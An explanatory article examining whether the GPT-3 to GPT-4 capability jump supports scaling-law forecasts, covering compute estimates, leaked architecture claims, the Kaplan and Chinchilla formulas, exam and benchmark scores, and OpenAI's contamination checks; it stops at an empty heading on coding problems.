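# The GPT-3 to GPT-4 capability jump as evidence for pretraining scaling forecasts

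## What were GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and how were they trained?

GPT-3 and GPT-4 are large language models, programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. OpenAI, an American AI company, published GPT-3 in May 2020 and released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Between those dates, scores on exams, coding tests and reasoning problems rose sharply, and people often cite the rise in the argument over scaling. Defenders of scaling hold that making the main stage of training bigger improves a model by an amount the developer can forecast. They point to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), in which the company reports forecasting some of GPT-4's results from models trained with at most a thousandth of its computing power. This evidence is hard to interpret because much besides size changed between the two models, and OpenAI has not disclosed most of the details.

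### How a language model learns

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, "unbelievable" might be split into "un", "believ" and "able". The model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, while a straight line fitted to data points has two, its slope and its height.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The developer feeds the model text, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. After "The capital of France is", most of the probability should go to "Paris". If it doesn't, the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make "Paris" slightly more probable. The procedure repeats this over hundreds of billions of tokens.

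The loss measures how bad a model's predictions are. For a single token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on that token, and one that gave it 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. The model's overall loss is the average over a large sample of text, and lower is better. Scaling laws are formulas that relate this average to the size of the training run.

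Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may respond with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of quiz questions are common on the web. OpenAI has sold base models to developers, with a notice in OpenAI's *davinci-002* that they "are not trained with instruction following" and that most customers should use something else.

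Post-training is the later training that makes the model answer "Paris". Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare answers to the same request, such as two summaries of one article, and mark the better one. Further training then rewards the model for producing the sort of answer people preferred. OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) and called the resulting models InstructGPT. They had the same architecture as GPT-3 and differed only in being fine-tuned on human data.

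Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that a training run uses. A rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of a guide to the research institute's database of AI models, explains where the six comes from. Running the model forward on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 10 billion tokens of text would therefore need roughly 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

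### The models in between

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes GPT-3's training as a "relatively straightforward scaling up" of the method behind GPT-2, with a larger model, a larger and more varied dataset, and longer training. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, while GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 570 gigabytes, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million parameters, and trained every model on 300 billion tokens. Scores on most tasks rose fairly smoothly with model size. Participants in the discussions behind the 2021 paper found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from scaling, and several expected much larger models to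 keep improving.

Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, OpenAI introduced Codex, a GPT model further trained on computer code, in July 2021. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) presented Codex along with HumanEval, a set of short Python problems later used to test GPT-4. The InstructGPT paper followed in March 2022.

GPT-3.5 is a family of models that OpenAI released from 2022 onward, and the naming confused people at the time. OpenAI's index for researchers, reproduced in the notes entry *GPT-3.5*, defined the series as models trained on a blend of text and code from before the last quarter of 2021. The base model was code-davinci-002. OpenAI post-trained it into text-davinci-002 and improved that into text-davinci-003, while "davinci" without a number remained the full-size GPT-3 of 2020. In late November 2022, OpenAI's newsletter introduced text-davinci-003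 as a new GPT-3 model. That same month OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a chat service built on GPT-3.5, which brought these models to the general public.

By then OpenAI had already finished pretraining GPT-4, in August 2022 according to the system card (a safety document) that accompanies the technical report. It spent about seven months on testing and post-training before the release. The public therefore saw the models in a slightly different order from the one in which OpenAI built them. OpenAI says the vast majority of GPT-4's pretraining data ends in September 2021, so GPT-4 did not have much newer text to learn from than GPT-3.5 had.

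"GPT-3 to GPT-4" therefore spans several intermediate models, and comparing the two endpoints combines the effects of a larger training run, more code in the training data, and training on human feedback, which the 2020 GPT-3 did not have. OpenAI's own tables of exam and benchmark scores avoid part of this problem by comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. But the gain from GPT-3.5 is different from the gain from GPT-3, and people who cite "the jump" do not always make clear which they mean.

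### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4

For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues published the number and width of layers, the batch size and the learning rate for all eight model sizes. OpenAI's equivalent account of GPT-4 is a few sentences long. OpenAI states that GPT-4 is a Transformer, the neural-network design that all the GPT models share, and that it takes both images and text as input. The company also says it pretrained GPT-4 to predict the next token, using publicly available data, such as internet text, and data licensed from other companies, and then applied RLHF.

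The report does not describe the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. OpenAI gave two reasons for withholding these details, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", and promised to share more with outside parties who could advise it on the trade-off. More than three years later, the company had still not published a parameter count for GPT-4 or its successors, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026). The graphs behind OpenAI's forecasts also show compute only relative to GPT-4, which is set at 1, so readers can see how much less compute the test models used but not the absolute amount for any model.

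Leaks have filled some of the gap. They describe GPT-4 as a mixture of experts, a design in which parts of the network have several parallel versions ("experts") with different parameters, and a router sends each token through only a few of them. Such a model can have a very large number of parameters but use relatively few for each token. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) traces the first public version of the leak to George Hotz, the founder of a self-driving company, who claimed in June 2023 that GPT-4 consisted of eight experts with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the PyTorch software library, wrote that he "might have heard the same".

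Patel and Wong (2023) published a longer account, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis on 10 July. They credit "many sources" but name none. According to a leaked version of the paywalled article, GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers, with 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, two of which handle each token, and its training run covered about 13 trillion tokens.

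The two accounts nearly agree on the total but differ by a factor of two on the number of experts. They could reflect honest but partial information, or they could be two versions of one rumour. The claims are plausible but unconfirmed, and OpenAI made no statement about them. Later technical work such as *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) uses the 16-expert description as a working estimate while noting that OpenAI has not disclosed the numbers, so its use there adds no new evidence.

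### How much compute went into each

GPT-3's training compute is easy to estimate because OpenAI reported the model's parameter count and the number of training tokens. Multiplying 175 billion parameters by 300 billion tokens and by six FLOP per parameter per token gives about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

The only figure for GPT-4's training compute is an outside estimate. Epoch AI currently puts it at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would be about 67 times GPT-3's, and labels the estimate "low-precision". OpenAI has not released a parameter count or a token count, so Epoch multiplied the number of chips, the duration of the run, the peak speed of a chip, and the share of that peak that a real training run achieves. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) uses a figure from Epoch's data of 57 million hours on Nvidia's A100 chip, equivalent to 25,000 chips running continuously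 for 95 days. An A100 peaks at 312 trillion operations a second, and large runs typically reach 30% to 50% of the peak.

The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions. The leaked architecture allows a separate calculation using the rule of six, counting only the experts active for each token. All the calculations are simple arithmetic on the figures above.

| Assumption about GPT-4 | FLOP | Multiple of GPT-3 |
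|---|---|---|
| 57 million A100-hours at 30% of peak speed | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 61 |
| The same at 33% (close to Epoch's published figure) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 67 |
| The same at 50% | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 102 |
| Leaked design, two active experts (222 billion parameters), 13 trillion tokens | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 55 |
| Leaked design, wrongly counting all 1.8 trillion parameters | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 446 |

The fourth row's estimate is a little low because it leaves out the parameters that every token passes through, whichever experts it goes to. Its closeness to the hardware estimate is only weak evidence that either is right, because Epoch describes its inputs for GPT-4 as secondhand reporting and both numbers may come from the same leak.

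Roughly 70 times is a fair central guess for how much more compute GPT-4 used than GPT-3, but it isn't precise to two digits. Epoch AI's guide uses GPT-4 as its example of a "speculative" entry, a grade whose 90% interval spans a factor of 31 in each direction. If that applied to compute alone, GPT-4 might have used anywhere from twice to two thousand times as much as GPT-3. But the grade describes whichever is least certain of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, so it probably overstates the doubt about compute. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate that their cost figures for models trained on GPUs, which start from the same kind of chip-hour figures, are accurate to within a factor of three or four. An error of a factor of three either way would put the compute ratio between about 20 and about 200.

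The ratio also counts only the final training run, but developers spend compute on experiments and failed attempts too. Cottier and colleagues put the total for developing a model at 1.2 to 4 times the final run. They estimate that GPT-4's final run cost about $40 million in hardware wear and energy, which is consistent with the leaked figure of $63 million given their margin of error. The ratio also mostly excludes post-training. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), which tested many models of different sizes, ignores fine-tuning compute because it is hard to estimate and only a small fraction of pretraining compute. That seems safe for models of this period, though fine-tuning may account for a larger share of the improvement than of the compute.

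If the leak is right, most of the extra compute went to processing more tokens. GPT-4 would have used only about 1.3 times as many parameters per token as GPT-3 but processed about 43 times as many tokens. (The 13 trillion tokens include repeat passes over the same text, according to fuller copies of the leak.) The commonly quoted total of 1.8 trillion parameters would therefore be a poor guide to the size of the run.

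Because so much of the record is missing, the claim that GPT-4 was predictable must be made more specific before anyone can judge it. Someone might have forecast its loss, its pass rate on programming problems, or how useful lawyers and programmers would find it, and an accurate forecast of its loss doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast of its usefulness. For each piece of evidence, it also matters whether the forecaster wrote the number down before the training run began or fitted a curve once the scores were public, and whether outsiders can check the result or only OpenAI holds the data.

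## What did the scaling laws of 2020 to 2022 predict?

The claim that larger pretraining runs bring predictable gains rests on formulas from four papers that appeared between January 2020 and March 2022. OpenAI researchers wrote three of them, including the GPT-3 paper, and researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wrote the fourth. The formulas for language models predict loss, and none is specific to GPT-4, so finding what they predicted for it requires putting its estimated training compute into them.

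### The power laws of 2020

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained Transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and measured each one's loss on held-out text. They left the parameters that represent the vocabulary out of these counts, which made the trends cleaner. The training text was about 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. A network's shape, such as whether it had many narrow layers or a few wide ones, changed the loss by only a few percent. Size mattered much more, and the researchers fitted a separate formula for each kind of size.

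| What grows | Formula for the loss | Effect of doubling it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | 5% lower |
| Training tokens (D) | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | 6% lower |
| Training compute (C), in petaflop/s-days | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | 3% lower |

A petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Each formula applies only when nothing else limits the model's performance, and the compute formula also assumes that the developer splits compute well between a larger model and more training text.

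These are power laws, which means that multiplying the compute by a given factor lowers the loss by the same percentage at any scale. The exponents are small, so halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute. But the trend held across eight orders of magnitude of compute, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the loss deviating from it at the top of that range.

They also worked out how to divide extra compute between model size and training text. With ten times more compute, a developer should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times more text. The split favors model size, even though doubling the text helps more than doubling the parameters in the table. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this is because a larger model gets more out of each token, so it needs fewer tokens and fewer training steps to reach a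 given loss.

The researchers had no theory of why the formulas worked, and they admitted that this made it hard to know when to trust them. They also expected the formulas to fail eventually. They recommended increasing the amount of text only slowly as compute grew, so the compute formula would at some point predict a lower loss than the data formula allowed for that much text. They estimated that this would happen at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, with a loss of about 1.7, and warned that the figures could be off by a factor of ten either way.

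"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) predicted that its compute formula would break down by about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than three times what GPT-3 used. The central estimate for GPT-4 is 24 times higher than that, above even the top of the range for the breakdown point, so applying the formula to a run of GPT-4's size meant extrapolating past where it was expected to hold. The prediction assumed that training data would grow as slowly as the paper recommended, and developers later dropped that recommendation.

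### GPT-3 as the first large test

GPT-3 has more than 100 times as many parameters as the largest model in the scaling paper. Brown and colleagues plotted its loss against training compute, along with the losses of its seven smaller versions and six additional tiny models. The power law continued for two more orders of magnitude with "only a slight (if any) departure". This was an in-house test, since all ten people who wrote the scaling paper also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper. But the formula was published four months before GPT-3's results, and the graph covers the whole range of sizes, so the result is good evidence that the trend in loss extends well beyond the models used to find it.

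Going from GPT-3 to GPT-4 meant extending the line by almost as much again. If GPT-4 used 70 times GPT-3's compute, the compute formula gives:

loss of GPT-4 ÷ loss of GPT-3 = (1/70)^0.050 ≈ 0.81

The formula gives a loss of 1.76 for GPT-3 and 1.43 for GPT-4, about 19% lower. Uncertainty about GPT-4's compute changes this difference little. The loss would be 14% lower if GPT-4 used 20 times as much compute as GPT-3, and 23% lower if it used 200 times as much.

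The 1.43 is somewhat suspect because Kaplan and colleagues had speculated that 1.7 might be roughly the lowest loss any model could reach on their text, since language is partly unpredictable. Their formula has no such floor, so the loss it predicts keeps falling towards zero.

### Irreducible loss

After "She opened the letter from", dozens of continuations are reasonable. A perfect model would spread its probability over all of them and would still have a loss above zero. This remainder is the irreducible loss. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, added it to the formula:

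loss = irreducible loss + (constant / compute)^exponent

"Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling" (2020) found that a power law plus a constant fitted the loss of Transformers trained on images, video, images paired with text, and mathematics problems. The constant estimates the lowest loss any model could reach, and models with a billion parameters had nearly reached it on images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels.

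For language, they could not get a meaningful estimate of the floor on the loss, even with the GPT-3 models in the data. Their formula for language therefore has no constant, and its exponent is 0.048, almost the same as before. With that exponent, 70 times more compute lowers the loss by 18%.

Leaving out the floor can distort a forecast, though. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports a refit of data from six Pythia models, open language models all trained on 300 billion tokens. Dropping the floor changed the fitted exponent for model size by nearly a factor of two. A straight line fitted to the total loss can match the available data and still be wrong beyond it. The 19% forecast assumes there is no floor, so it probably overstates how far the total loss would fall.

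### Why a small fall in loss can go with a large rise in scores

A fall in loss of 19% or less can go with a sharp rise in exam scores, partly because loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with what exams test. Suppose that one token in a hundred is the answer to a calculation, and that a better model raises the probability of the right answer from 0.1 to 0.9. The loss on that token falls by 2.2. Averaged over all hundred tokens, the fall is only 0.022, or about 1% of a typical loss of 2, even though the model has gone from usually failing at the calculation to usually succeeding.

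Tasks with several steps magnify the effect. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete ten steps without a mistake about 35% of the time. At 98% per step, it will do so 82% of the time.

GPT-3's arithmetic improved sharply between two model sizes whose predicted losses differed little. The 13-billion-parameter version solved two-digit additions and subtractions only about half the time, and every other type of arithmetic problem less than 10% of the time. The full 175-billion-parameter model got 100% of the two-digit additions and 80% of the three-digit ones. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the 2,000 three-digit additions in their test and found only 17, so memorized answers explain little of the gain. Both models trained on the same number of tokens, so the larger one used about 13 times as much compute, for which the 2020 formula predicts a loss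 only about 12% lower.

Henighan and colleagues found a related effect in images. As their models grew, the loss on predicting images flattened out near its floor. But when they trained the same models further to classify photographs, performance kept improving with model size. They suggested that the last small reductions in loss may capture much of the meaning in the data.

This is reassuring for people who hope that scaling will keep working, but it makes loss a poor tool for forecasting any particular benchmark score. You cannot tell from the formula that arithmetic will improve suddenly between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, or at what size the next skill will appear.

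### The Chinchilla revision

In March 2022, five months before OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4, DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) overturned the advice on how to divide compute between model size and training data. DeepMind trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. One of its three methods varied model size at nine fixed levels of compute, and at each level the loss was lowest at an intermediate size. All three methods found that parameters and training tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion, so that ten times more compute should go with about three times more of each.

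"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) gives two main reasons for its disagreement with the 2020 paper. The first concerns the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the parameters is and which developers usually lower during a run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models and treated the loss partway through a long run as the loss of a shorter run. But a model partway through a long run has a higher loss than a model whose schedule was meant to end there. This distorted the comparison between short and long runs and helped tip the result towards bigger models. The second reason is that many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the best division of compute between model size and training data shifts as models grow.

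For a budget of 10²¹ FLOP, the optimal model size was 4.68 billion parameters under the 2020 formulas and 2.86 billion under DeepMind's. DeepMind trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one performed better.

The bigger test used the compute budget of Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model. That budget was about 190 times the highest of those nine levels, so the test required extrapolating far beyond them. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that the best model for that budget would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They trained one with 70 billion and named it Chinchilla. In the table, MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, and BIG-bench is a large collection of varied tasks, of which Hoffmann and colleagues used 62.

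| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| MMLU | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 74.5% | 77.4% |

Chinchilla also predicted text better on all 19 collections tested, but the improvements were mostly small, with a median of about 4%. This modest fall in loss accompanied gains of seven to eleven points on several tests. Hoffmann and colleagues advised some caution about the loss figures because Chinchilla had trained on over four times as much text and was more likely to have seen the test passages before.

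Some of Chinchilla's lead over Gopher came from changes other than the new balance between model size and data. Chinchilla also used a different optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), stored its parameters more precisely during training, and had a slightly different tokenizer and data mix. In a trial on a model with 680 million parameters, the optimizer and precision changes alone noticeably lowered the loss, but nobody measured how much the changes contributed at full scale. With only two large runs to compare, the result is one successful prediction about the best model size and doesn't confirm the whole predicted curve.

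### What Chinchilla changed in forecasts for GPT-4

The change was most visible in the recommended design of a GPT-4-sized run. The next table applies each formula to 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the central estimate of GPT-4's training compute. The rows for Hoffmann and colleagues are interpolated between the model sizes they list.

| Basis | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, scaling up from GPT-3 | 3.8 trillion | 0.9 trillion |
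| Hoffmann and colleagues, lowest loss at each level of compute | about 400 billion | about 9 trillion |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, fitted loss formula | about 220 billion | about 16 trillion |
| Leaked description of GPT-4 | 222 billion active per token | 13 trillion |

If the unconfirmed leak is accurate, OpenAI divided its compute much as DeepMind's paper advised. The comparison is only suggestive, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formulas to ordinary models, not to a mixture of experts.

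The forecast for the loss changed too. Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted formula has a floor:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The Hoffmann formula gives a loss of 2.00 for GPT-3's parameters and tokens, and 1.83 for a run with GPT-4's compute, with either Hoffmann row in the table. These absolute values aren't comparable with those from the 2020 formula, because the text and the tokens differ. The total loss falls by about 8%, less than half the percentage drop the 2020 formula gives, but the part above the floor falls by more than half, from 0.31 to 0.14. About a quarter of the forecast improvement comes from better method rather than more compute, because correcting GPT-3's shortage of data would already lower the loss to 1.96 with the same compute.

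It is unclear how far to trust this formula. One of the three methods used by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that sets the best model size, while the other two gave 0.49 and 0.50. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt based on partly reconstructed data, challenges the intervals. For a model of GPT-3's size, one of the three methods puts the best amount of training data at 3.7 trillion tokens and another puts it at 12 trillion. A forecaster in 2022 could use published formulas to predict that the loss would keep falling smoothly, but the formulas gave different answers about how far. To predict the loss accurately, a developer had to fit a curve to small models that shared the large model's recipe, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.

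### Three claims that people run together

People who cite the scaling laws in arguments about GPT-4 may mean that loss falls along a power law as training is scaled up, that benchmark scores rise as loss falls, or that pretraining alone will lead to general intelligence. The papers support these claims to very different degrees.

The papers fitted their scaling laws to loss, and their claim that loss falls smoothly with scale has held up well over a very wide range. The exponents, the loss floor and the advice on dividing compute between model size and training data all changed from 2020 to 2022. These changes don't undermine the claim much, but they do make the smooth curve a safer prediction than any particular number read off it.

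The claim about benchmark scores rests on observation. Kaplan and colleagues listed it as an open question and noted that smooth improvement in loss could hide sudden changes in ability. The GPT-3 and Chinchilla papers found that scores rise on average as loss falls, but unevenly. On MMLU, Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects, gaining 14 points in anatomy and 12 in professional law, but it scored five points lower in college mathematics and did no better in machine learning. None of these papers' formulas for language predicts a test score, so forecasting one takes a second step, either fitting scores directly or extrapolating past records, as outside forecasters did.

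None of the four papers tested whether pretraining alone leads to general intelligence, and Brown and colleagues doubted that it would. They noted that pretraining gives every token equal weight regardless of its importance, and that a useful assistant has to pursue goals as well as make predictions. They wrote that scaling up prediction alone "is likely to hit limits" and suggested learning from human judgements, fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, and adding images. OpenAI did all three with GPT-4, so the released model's scores cannot show how far prediction alone would have got.

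## How large were the gains on exams, coding and reasoning, and do the scores hold up?

The scaling formulas predict loss, so the evidence that GPT-4 was a large step beyond its predecessors has to come from tests. OpenAI published GPT-4's results on 34 exams and programming sets and on seven standard benchmarks, alongside GPT-3.5's. Outsiders soon disputed some of these numbers, mostly over contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. The best-known dispute is over the claim that GPT-4 beat 90% of people who take the American bar exam.

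### Benchmark scores

The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scores below come from OpenAI. GPT-3's older scores come from Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who created the test, for MMLU, from Chen and colleagues for HumanEval, and from Brown and colleagues for the other four. All the scores are percentages of correct answers except those on DROP, which gives partial credit.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
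|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple choice in 57 subjects | 43.9 | 70.0 | 86.4 |
| AI2 Reasoning Challenge | Grade-school science | 51.5 | 85.2 | 96.3 |
| HellaSwag | Common sense about everyday events | 79.3 | 85.5 | 95.3 |
| WinoGrande | Working out whom or what a sentence refers to | 77.7 | 81.6 | 87.5 |
| DROP | Reading a passage and calculating from it | 36.5 | 64.1 | 80.9 |
| HumanEval | Short Python problems | 0 | 48.1 | 67.0 |
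| GSM-8K | Grade-school math word problems | – | 57.1 | 92.0 |

In percentage points, most of the rise on several of these tests came before GPT-4. GPT-3.5 had already gained 26 of the 42.5 points that separate GPT-3 from GPT-4 on MMLU, and 48 of the 67 on HumanEval. Measured by error rate, the two steps on MMLU look about equal, since each roughly halved the errors, from 56% for GPT-3 to 30% for GPT-3.5 and 14% for GPT-4. Neither measure is obviously the right one.

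GPT-3's zero on HumanEval reflects its training data as well as its size. Codex had only 12 billion parameters but solved 28.8% of the problems because of its extra training on code. Plotting HumanEval scores against training compute from GPT-3 onward therefore overstates the effect of compute, since the gain came partly from data.

The 35-point rise on GSM-8K is the largest between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the hardest to interpret. OpenAI's table lists chain-of-thought prompting, in which the solved examples in the prompt show their working, for GPT-4 but not for GPT-3.5. OpenAI also mixed some of the benchmark's practice problems into GPT-4's pretraining data. Small gains per step also compound on multi-step problems. On a four-step problem, getting each step right 87% of the time gives 57% correct answers, and getting each step right 98% of the time gives 92%.

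### Exam scores

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on recent official exam papers and on exams from commercial study books for 2022 and 2023. For most multiple-choice tests, OpenAI adjusted its prompts on one version and ran another once for the reported score. GPT-4 wrote an explanation before choosing each answer. Human graders marked the written answers, and one or two contractors with relevant experience graded the formal essays.

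GPT-3.5 can't read images, so it usually got only a meaningless file name when a question included a picture. The fairest comparison is therefore with GPT-4 given only text. In this selection from OpenAI's results, the figures in brackets are percentiles among human test-takers.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4, text only | GPT-4 with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (of 400) | 213 (10th) | 298 (90th) | 298 (90th) |
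| LSAT, for law school admission | 149 (40th) | 161 (83rd) | 163 (88th) |
| GRE Quantitative, for graduate school (of 170) | 147 (25th) | 157 (62nd) | 163 (80th) |
| GRE Verbal (of 170) | 154 (63rd) | 165 (96th) | 169 (99th) |
| GRE Writing (of 6) | 4 (54th) | 4 (54th) | 4 (54th) |
| Biology Olympiad semifinal (of 150) | 43 (31st–33rd) | 87 (99th–100th) | 87 (99th–100th) |
| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment | 53% | 75% | 75% |
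| AP Calculus BC (of 5) | 1 (0–7th) | 4 (43rd–59th) | 4 (43rd–59th) |
| AP English Language (of 5) | 2 (14th–44th) | 2 (14th–44th) | 2 (14th–44th) |
| AP English Literature (of 5) | 2 (8th–22nd) | 2 (8th–22nd) | 2 (8th–22nd) |
| AMC 10, a school math contest (of 150) | 36 (10th–19th) | 36 (10th–19th) | 30 (6th–12th) |
| AMC 12, for older students (of 150) | 30 (4th–8th) | 48 (19th–40th) | 60 (45th–66th) |
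| LeetCode programming problems (of 166) | 20 | 55 | 55 |
| Codeforces rating | 260 (below 5th) | 392 (below 5th) | 392 (below 5th) |

With text input only, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on 24 of the 34 results and tied on the other ten. Three of the ties were Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take. GPT-3.5 already had the top mark on those three. The other ties include all three tests that mainly assess writing about texts and ideas. AP exams have only five possible marks, so a tie can hide some improvement, but GPT-4's percentiles in English were also low.

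Results on mathematics contests were erratic. With images, GPT-4 scored 30 on the AMC 10, which means it got 5 of 25 questions right, the average for random guessing among five options. On the harder AMC 12 it got 10 right. Scores on such short tests vary a lot by chance. A model that gets 30% of such questions right in the long run will typically get between about 3 and 12 right on a single paper. The drop from 36 to 30 on the AMC 10 is a difference of one question, too small to mean anything, and the doubling on the AMC 12 is weaker evidence of progress than it looks.

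Codeforces is a website that runs programming contests and rates participants the way chess players are rated. OpenAI ran each model on ten recent contests with about six problems each, allowed ten attempts per problem, and computed the rating each model would settle at if it kept performing at that level. The models solved nothing in about half of the simulated contests, which gives a rating of zero and lowers the average. GPT-4's best single contest earned a rating of about 1,300, and GPT-3.5's about 1,000. New contest problems are written to be unlike earlier ones, so this was the hardest test of reasoning in the set. GPT-4 did badly on it, though slightly better than GPT-3.5.

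User preferences also shifted less than the best exam results. OpenAI collected 5,214 prompts from users of ChatGPT and its developer service, and showed human raters an answer from each model without saying which was which. The raters preferred GPT-4's answer to the older model's on 70.2% of the prompts.

### OpenAI's check for leaked questions

A model that has seen an exam during training can score well without being able to solve its questions. To check for this, OpenAI removed spaces and symbols from the test questions and the pretraining data, then searched the data for three random 50-character strings from each question. It counted a question as contaminated if any of the three appeared. For each exam, OpenAI also calculated a score without the contaminated questions and reported the lower of the two scores.

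The share of contaminated questions ranged from none on the bar exam to 100% on GRE Writing, which consists of two published essay prompts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on some of the multiple-choice tests and on HumanEval. OpenAI didn't publish GPT-4's score on the contaminated HumanEval problems, but it can be calculated from the other two numbers.

| Test | Questions flagged | Correct, flagged questions | Correct, clean questions |
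|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT (100 questions) | 39% | 64% | 84% |
| GRE Quantitative (40) | 35% | 71% | 88% |
| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment (1,080) | 19% | 73% | 75% |
| AP English Literature (55) | 82% | 76% | 60% |
| AP English Language (45) | 53% | 58% | 48% |
| HumanEval | 25% | about 71% | 65.6% |

On the LSAT, GPT-4 did much better on the questions that the contamination check did not flag. Dropping the flagged questions would have raised its score from 163 to 169, or from the 88th percentile to the 97th. In AP English Literature, GPT-4 did worse on the unflagged questions, but there were only ten of them, and it got six right. The medical test is a better guide because it is much larger. GPT-4 did slightly worse on its 200 flagged questions than on the other 880. Even at the upper end of the margin of error, having seen the text would have added less than five percentage points to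 the score on the flagged questions, and so less than one point to the total of 75%.

Benchmarks showed the same pattern. GPT-4's score on HumanEval fell from 67.0% to 65.6% without the flagged problems. About 21% of a sample from DROP was contaminated, but the score on the rest was no lower. Estimated contamination was around 1% or less for MMLU and GSM-8K. OpenAI left BIG-bench out of its results after finding that portions of it had accidentally got into the training set.

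These checks are somewhat useful, but OpenAI lists several weaknesses in them. They miss questions that appear in the training data with slightly different wording. They also produce false alarms, because they compare only the question or its reading passage and ignore the answer. This probably explains why GPT-4 did badly on some of the most heavily flagged exams, since seeing a passage from a novel in training doesn't teach a model how to answer an exam question about it. OpenAI also didn't check the post-training data, arguing that it was too small to be likely to contain any particular question.

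Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called OpenAI's contamination check "superficial and sloppy" in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*. The check would miss a math problem that had been copied onto a web page with the names and numbers changed. They suggested comparing questions by meaning, using a model to turn each text into a list of numbers and then measuring how far apart the lists are. They conceded that there is no objective cutoff for when two questions are too similar. OpenAI should still have tried this, and the small effects it measured apply only to text copied nearly word for word.

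GPT-4's results on translated MMLU questions are some evidence against simple copying. OpenAI machine-translated the questions into 26 languages, and in 24 of them GPT-4 scored higher than the best earlier model had in English. The translated questions are very unlikely to have been in the training data. GPT-4 could still have learned the answer to a particular question in English and used it in another language, so the result rules out recall of exact wording but not recall of facts.

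Contamination would affect comparisons of GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and with GPT-3 differently. The training data for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ended at about the same time, so old questions were about equally likely to be in both. A leak would inflate the gap between these two models only to the extent that GPT-4 memorized more of its training data. GPT-3 came out before MMLU and HumanEval existed, so it couldn't have been trained on these tests, while GPT-4 could have been.

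### Coding problems from before and after the cutoff

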